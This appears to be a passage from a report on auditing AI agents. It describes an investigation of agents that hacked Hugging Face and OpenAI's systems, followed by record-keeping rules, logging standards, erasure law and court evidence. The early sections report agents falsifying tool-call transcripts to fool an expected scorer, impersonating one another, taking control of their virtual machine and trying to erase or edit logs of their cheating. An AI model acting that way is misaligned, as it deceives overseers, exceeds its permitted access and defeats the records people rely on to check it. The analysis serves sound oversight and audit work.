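Any agent could post on the board under any name, so Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. Once they had the larger dataset, they could trace almost any message to a transcript, and they found that names were usually consistent.

The agents also ran into the same problem. On the morning of 13 July, one reported that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action it had not intended. Another agent reasoned that someone could be doing this deliberately. In response, agents began posting public keys under their names and signing their later messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages.

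Nobody else vouched for these keys, so a signature did not show that the first agent to claim a name was entitled to it. Some agents checked signatures before acting, but at least one considered checking, decided not to, and then told the others that it had acted on a signed instruction.

Investigators can still check these signatures on a copy of the board, which would expose any rewording of the signed messages. But less than 1% of the board's messages are signed, all from the last day in scope.

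### Falsified tool calls

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had solved each task. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the belief gave the agents a reason to falsify their transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in doing so.

Some succeeded, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In these calls, the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. In one case a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small tests like this one and easy to recognise. They found no agent that had falsified a long series of tool calls to make a cheat look like an honest solution.

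The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases that the team knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. A more ambitious falsification might also leave no evidence. The team considers this unlikely because it would then expect to see attempts of intermediate skill too, and it saw none.

A hash chain would not have exposed these entries because they were already false when the harness recorded them, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. Other evidence revealed what the agents had done. The transcript still showed their preparations, and the agents announced their successes on the board and discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning. An investigator with only a list of tool calls would have found the falsification much harder to detect.

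A recorder on the agent's machine might not have helped either. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandboxes. They could have tampered with an operating-system recorder inside that virtual machine, so a reliable one would have had to run outside it.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the team. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read a different record, and OpenAI does not say that they do. The team assumed that a scorer reading transcripts would have used the same kind the team received. The team's account is stronger on whether false results reached the transcripts, because it describes particular cases.

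### Could agents have changed the records later?

Falsifying new tool calls could not help an agent whose transcript already showed it cheating to get an answer, so such agents wanted to change the existing entries. Many edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not change the transcripts the team read, which a separate system had produced. Others hoped to cause a reset that would wipe their recent entries.

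Wijk and colleagues found no successful later edit up to 13 July. A successful edit could have removed evidence of it, so this finding depends partly on reports on the board, where agents trying to cause resets kept saying they had failed.

The period after 13 July is much less clear. The agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator control of the cluster of machines that ran Artifactory. The team had no transcripts from that period, so it cannot rule out that agents used their wider access to alter earlier transcripts.

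The board is more exposed to tampering because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after the agents had gained this access. The period of risk may have begun before 19 July, since the team reports that agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by 13 July. The team still thinks it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board. In the transcripts it read, agents sometimes tried to delete or edit messages but never succeeded, and they had little reason to try. These arguments are reasonable, but a copy of the board from 12 July would have been stronger evidence, because anyone could have compared it with the later copy.

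The transcripts might serve as a partial substitute. If a transcript shows an agent successfully posting a message that is missing from the board, someone may have deleted it. The team built a database of messages from the transcripts, for another purpose. It contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, while the board held about 70,000 messages and files. The team attributes most of the excess to messages that agents tried and failed to post, and some of it to duplicates. Until someone separates the failed posts from the successful ones, the difference neither indicates deletion nor rules it out.

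OpenAI's repairs also affected the evidence. When it replaced Artifactory on 6 July, the new server started without the messages that agents had left on the old one. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so those messages may survive. The team saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

### AI models as investigators

Hugging Face writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). No small team could have read them in six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

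For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts, a model went through every transcript and listed the most relevant entries. Other models then read the best examples and wrote up their conclusions. They produced well over a thousand pages, which Wijk and colleagues could only spot-check.

The team caught some of the errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. An analyst described an agent using stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding title, without making clear that this was deceptive. The team found that the model often adopted the point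 of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, but the same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so it was investigating copies of itself and their collaborators. The team noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests that the team could have reduced this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the work. Safety filters initially obstructed this team too, until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

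These weaknesses matter more for some findings than for others. Anyone with the data can recount the messages or recheck the 429 signatures. A tool call that matches a message on the board is also easy to confirm once a model has found it. Claims about motives, and the finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, depend far more on the model's judgement. In tests by Dai and colleagues, AI readers missed many altered transcripts, which is another reason for caution about what the models did not find.

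### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the team. The questions did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or its handling of the incident. The dates matter because they end just as the agents' ability to alter the records was growing.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The team's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so many of the others appear as paraphrases. OpenAI also withheld how often resets occurred and how the team estimated the activity that the resets erased, so readers can't check that part of the coverage estimate. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

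The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credits. They acknowledge that they considered METR's relationships with AI companies and the risk of discouraging others from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied the data that showed the limits of its first selection.

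OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the team could not question it or rerun the test the way AISI later did with Mythos 5.

Outsiders have since tried to reconstruct the attack without OpenAI's records. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which Swarm traces published on 25 September, relies on evidence the agents left in public. Its investigators, who include people from Parse and Palisade Research, have released a redacted dataset that anyone can download. They report that agents tried to remove traces of their work. A reader would still need the transcripts to learn whether those agents were hiding from people, trying to fool a scorer or just tidying up.

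## Do the records that rules require settle what happened?

To check OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected its graders' or monitors' logs, an outsider would need to know which logs OpenAI means, which dates the statement covers and what would count as an effect. Zhao and colleagues argue that whoever makes a claim about an agent should settle such matters before anyone looks at the evidence. They call a claim auditable if it specifies four things:

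- the policy the agent had to follow, and which version of it
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and that an auditor can obtain them
- the rule for getting from the records to a verdict

Zhao and colleagues take this test from professional auditing, where accountants ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails the test before anyone opens a log. Zhao and colleagues leave out other parts of audit practice, such as sampling and auditor independence, so their verdicts are not professional audit opinions.

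### A claim about three comments

Suppose the firm from the earlier example says, "Our agent made three comments and edited none." An auditor can't check that sentence as it stands, because it names no repository, account or dates. The firm could rewrite it like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The firm's instructions to the agent, version 2: post no more than three comments, and edit none |
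| Actions and period | All comments and edits from the account fixbot in the project's repository, 1 to 7 October 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log (the firm's harness); the discussion threads and the organisation's audit log (GitHub); hourly event files (GH Archive, copying GitHub's public events) |
| Decision rule | A fourth comment or any edit contradicts the claim. Support requires complete records that contain neither |

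The new claim is narrower than the old one because it covers only one account. It could be true even if the agent posted ten comments from a second account. The firm can't easily widen it to "everything the agent posted", because GitHub doesn't know which accounts an agent controls. Readers should therefore compare the auditable version with the original sentence to see what the firm has dropped.

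The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim. It is contradicted if the records establish that a genuine action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

An undecidable verdict does not imply a violation. In the email case by Zhao and colleagues, the firm loses an hour of its approval log while moving data to new storage, and the auditor finds no approval for an email from that hour. Reporting a violation would be wrong, because the approval may have been in the missing records. The auditor can still criticise the firm for losing them, as a separate finding.

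The agent's settings don't settle the claim either. Even if the firm had blocked its agent from editing comments, the settings would show only what the agent should have been able to do that week rather than what it did.

### Why the agent's log can't support the claim

The short proof about the omitted email depends on a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave things out. An independent writer, such as GitHub, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

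The proof also applies to the three comments. If the agent edits its second comment and leaves the edit out of its log, the log is the same as if no edit had happened. A sound rule that uses only this log must therefore return "undecidable" in both cases, because "supported" would be wrong if the edit happened and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

The same reasoning applies whenever a violation could occur without changing any independent record used to check the rule, however well hash chains and signatures protect the agent's log. An independent record helps only if it would show an action missing from the agent's log. GitHub's audit log would show the edit, but the firm's mail server log would not.

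A claim is much easier to contradict than to confirm. If GitHub recorded an edit from fixbot on 3 October, every history that fits the records includes that edit, so any claim that rules out the edit is false, however many other records have disappeared. But if the violation is that something didn't happen, such as nobody approving a comment, the auditor needs a complete log of approvals as well as proof that the agent posted the comment.

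Zhao and colleagues apply the argument to approvals too. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve the exact wording of each comment, and only the harness recorded that someone did. The same records would also fit a history in which nobody approved anything. To support the claim of approval, an auditor needs an independent record of both the approval and the wording. Even that record can't establish whether the approver read the comment carefully.

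These are necessary conditions. An auditor who has an independent record still has to show that no action could have gone around it.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

In the model, the audited party can omit actions but cannot invent them. But Dai and colleagues made a harness add a false test report, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts.

The argument against relying on the agent's log still holds if log entries can be invented. More histories could then have produced the same log, so the auditor has even less reason to choose one. But contradictions become less certain. If the agent's log is the only evidence that it edited a comment, the edit may never have happened, and somebody with access to the log could have inserted the entry to embarrass the firm.

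An agent is more likely to invent something that makes it look good. If the firm claims that its agent ran every test before each comment, a log with invented test runs would appear to support the claim. Zhao and colleagues' practical advice is better than their model here, because they tell auditors to match records in both directions. An auditor who looks for each logged test run in an independent record would find nothing to match the invented ones.

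The model also assumes that independent writers are accurate and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. The second assumption fails if an attacker signs in with stolen credentials, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done with those they collected. Records can also be incomplete for more ordinary reasons, such as a delay in GitHub's audit log.

Some policies also can't be checked from any log field. An auditor can count edits mechanically, but somebody has to read the comments to judge whether they broke a rule such as "disclose no identifying information."

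Zhao and colleagues have not tried their method on a real agent, but they describe the test that is still needed. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete parts of it, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict and how often they reported a violation that hadn't occurred.

### The verdict when a record is missing

Suppose all the records for the claim about fixbot have survived. The agent's log lists three comments. GitHub's threads show three comments from the account, none with an edit mark, and the audit log shows no edits or deletions in the repository that week. GH Archive has three matching events. The auditor proceeds as follows:

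1. Look for each comment in the agent's log on GitHub, to confirm that it really appeared.
2. Look for each of fixbot's comments on GitHub in the agent's log, to find any that the log left out.
3. Add up the comments still visible and any that someone deleted. Here that is three plus zero.
4. Compare the original wording in GH Archive with the wording on GitHub now.

Everything matches, so the claim is supported. The table shows what the verdict would be if some of the records were missing and the rest still showed three comments and no edits.

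| Missing record | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | Supported | GitHub's records cover what the account did |
| GitHub's threads and audit log | Undecidable | An edit could be absent from both remaining records |
| GH Archive | Supported | GitHub's records are enough, unless someone suspects that GitHub changed them later |
| GitHub's records and GH Archive | Undecidable | Only the agent's log is left |

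The firm controls the agent's log and will probably offer it first, but the auditor does not need it. The log becomes important if an employee also uses fixbot, or if someone asks why the agent posted the comments.

Losing GitHub's records is much more serious. GH Archive might not show a later edit, and a fourth comment could have fallen into one of its gaps. The archive could still contradict the claim if it contained a fourth comment from fixbot that was missing from the agent's log.

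The firm also can't obtain the audit log by itself, because only the owners of the project's organisation can open it. If they refuse, the firm's claim fails the requirement that the auditor can obtain the records. If they would agree but nobody asks until May 2027, the entries for October will have expired. The surviving threads would still show edits to the comments that remain, but somebody could have deleted an entire discussion, so the verdict would be undecidable.

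### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that fixes bugs on GitHub would probably fall into neither group, so the Act's logging rules wouldn't apply to the firm's three comments.

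Where the rules do apply, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from data such as their faces, so there is no such list for agents. The remote identification systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

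Both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires each to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can demand access to a provider's logs. All of these duties cover only logs the company controls.

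Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, much longer than they must keep the logs. A regulator who investigates an agent three years later may therefore find a full description of how its logging worked but no log entries.

Companies only have to keep the logs that the AI system generates automatically. The articles on logging don't require anyone else to record the same actions, or the logs to be tamper-evident. If fixbot were a high-risk system, the firm could comply by keeping the agent's own log, which can't support the claim about the three comments. GitHub's audit log would still expire on GitHub's schedule.

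None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that postponed them. It was due to enter into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The logging rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The EU adopted the amendment partly because the technical standards were late. According to the recitals in Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this delay and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

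### The two logging standards

Standards fill in details that the Act leaves open. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical groundwork and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. Once the EU formally cites a European standard, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers.

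CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the version of the international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, allows an outside system to do the logging. A company could therefore use a proxy or a separate server as its second writer, but the draft presents this as one of several options. Checks for completeness and tampering are also optional, listed among the things that logging "can" involve.

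Companies must choose which events to log according to risk. If the firm decided that edits to comments carry little risk, its log could be complete by its own criteria and still omit the one action in dispute. The draft requires the firm to explain these criteria in its documentation, so an auditor could at least discover that the log was never meant to include edits.

According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft lets third parties see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store them securely and later delete them. A volunteer like Demir, who challenged the malicious code in myNetwork, would presumably have to rely on the operator's goodwill or an official investigation.

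The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), puts its duties mainly on providers. Its retention rule is more useful to investigators than a flat six months. If a system might cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to determine, from the system's own automatic logs, whether it worked as approved and within its intended purpose. That resembles an auditable claim, because the intended purpose serves as the policy. However, all the evidence comes from the audited system, so the logs can't rule out unrecorded actions.

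The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. An agent's log could therefore record that the harness waited for a person's approval and none arrived, which is better evidence than an unexplained gap.

Neither document is a finished European standard. The international one was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and CEN lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for its European version. National bodies finished commenting on prEN 18229-1 on 27 July 2026, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), and CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for that standard. On that timetable, both are still drafts in December 2026, and companies will have about six months with the finished texts before the first logging duties apply.

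### The audit fields in AIMS

AIMS, the agent identity model introduced earlier, applies to agents generally, whether or not their use is high-risk. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident. According to API Evangelist, each record must include the agent's authenticated identifier, the user it acts for, the resource it requested and the decision on that request. It must also include any security checks that influenced the decision and a correlation ID, a shared reference that lets investigators match entries about the same request in different logs.

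Such a record of one of fixbot's comments would show that the agent asked to post in a particular repository on an employee's behalf and got permission. Zhao and colleagues point out that the minimum fields include the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The text of a comment is another such detail, so a record with only the minimum fields would look the same whether the agent had posted "All tests pass" or "The tests I ran pass".

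In AIMS, a separate authorization server issues the agent's permissions and could write a second record. That server receives the agent's request for a token but not necessarily each comment the agent posts with it. Its log could show that fixbot had permission to comment, but an auditor would still need GitHub's records to count the comments.

A requirement in AIMS binds only people who choose to implement AIMS, and it creates no legal duty. The working group's first version is from September 2026 and is still a work in progress.

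| Rule | Who must act | How long to keep logs | Independent writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | At least six months, with exceptions | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 24970 draft | Organisations that adopt it | The organisation sets a policy | Presented as an option |
| prEN 18229-1 draft | Mainly providers | Long enough to identify and attribute irreversible harm | Traceability relies on the system's own logs |
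| AIMS draft | Those who implement it | The minimum audit fields don't set a period | The authorization server can act as one for permissions |

There is a case for not legally requiring an independent party to create the logs. The EU wrote the logging rules so that companies and regulators could monitor risky systems, and even an incomplete log can show that a system is failing. A second record of everything would cost money and create another store of personal data.

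Zhao and colleagues make a more limited proposal, in which each organisation would name a second writer for every type of action with serious consequences, regularly match that writer's records with the agent's log, and keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. This would take little work for comments on GitHub, because GitHub already writes the record. The firm would have to arrange access before the record expired, which is reasonable to ask.

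*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people and AI systems work together, for example when nobody is sure who is supposed to check a result, and that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture this. Logging who delegated what would help explain a failure, but if the operator writes those entries too, they need independent confirmation like the rest of the log.

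### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Logs of an agent's comments usually contain personal data, such as the names of the people it replied to. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can have an organisation erase their data in some circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. Exceptions include data the organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims.

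A common way to erase data without breaking an append-only log is to keep only a hash of each comment in the log and store the text elsewhere. When someone makes a valid erasure request, the firm deletes the text and leaves the hash. An auditor can still count the comments and see when the agent logged them, but can no longer read them.

A hash alone may not hide the data, though. Suppose a firm has 200 employees and its log contains hashes of their email addresses. Anyone with the staff list can hash all 200 addresses and see which match. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to each address or comment before hashing it, and deleting that number when it deletes the text.

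That makes the hash less useful as evidence. A maintainer with a genuine notification email could check its wording against a bare hash, but she can't check it against this one without the random number. The firm therefore has to choose between a hash that might let outsiders guess the original text and one that nobody can use after the deletion.

Zhang's plan to encrypt entries and destroy their keys is convenient when there are many backups, because they all become unreadable at once. It fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key. It is also awkward when a comment concerns two people, one who wants it erased and one who needs it as evidence. Neither approach affects the copies in GH Archive or in people's mailboxes.

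The firm can have someone outside the agent's control approve each erasure and record the reason, to stop the agent from passing off a cover-up as a privacy request. It should also suspend routine deletion once a dispute begins, which the exception for legal claims may allow. After a legitimate erasure, the remaining records can still support the claim that fixbot posted three comments, but nobody can establish what it wrote without another copy and a way to authenticate it.

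### Machine records in court

In US federal courts, whoever offers a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. Courts don't require mathematical proof that the record is complete. For a machine's record, the party offering it can describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify such records in writing, and to certify a copy by showing that its hash matches the original's. EU law presumes that a timestamp from an approved provider shows the correct time and that the data has not changed since.

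The standard for authenticating a record is fairly low. The firm could easily authenticate its agent's log, but the maintainers could still argue that the log omits an edit. They would probably win that argument if they had GitHub's record of the edit. Without it, the court would have to decide how much to trust the firm's log on its own.

Courts can trust such records too readily. In England, they long presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. Hundreds of people who ran post offices were convicted after the Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls. It later emerged that faults in the system could cause such shortfalls. The accused could see that the figures were wrong but had little access to the records that would have proved it. People accused on the basis of an agent's log could face the same problem.

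The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to test their records before a dispute. A company should pick one important task that an agent performs and try to reconstruct it from records alone, including the agent's instructions, the credentials it used, the people and systems it contacted and the approvals it needed. It should also check which of those records someone could edit and which would still exist 90 days later. The firm thinks a regulator, an insurer or opposing counsel is likely to ask the same questions.

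A court can also hold a missing record against the party that lost it, which an auditor using the test by Zhao and colleagues can't do. In US federal civil cases, if a party should have preserved electronic evidence for a lawsuit but let it disappear to keep it from the other side, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable to that party. Because the rule depends on the party's intent, it is much less clear how a judge should apply it when an agent deleted the evidence and nobody at the company knew.
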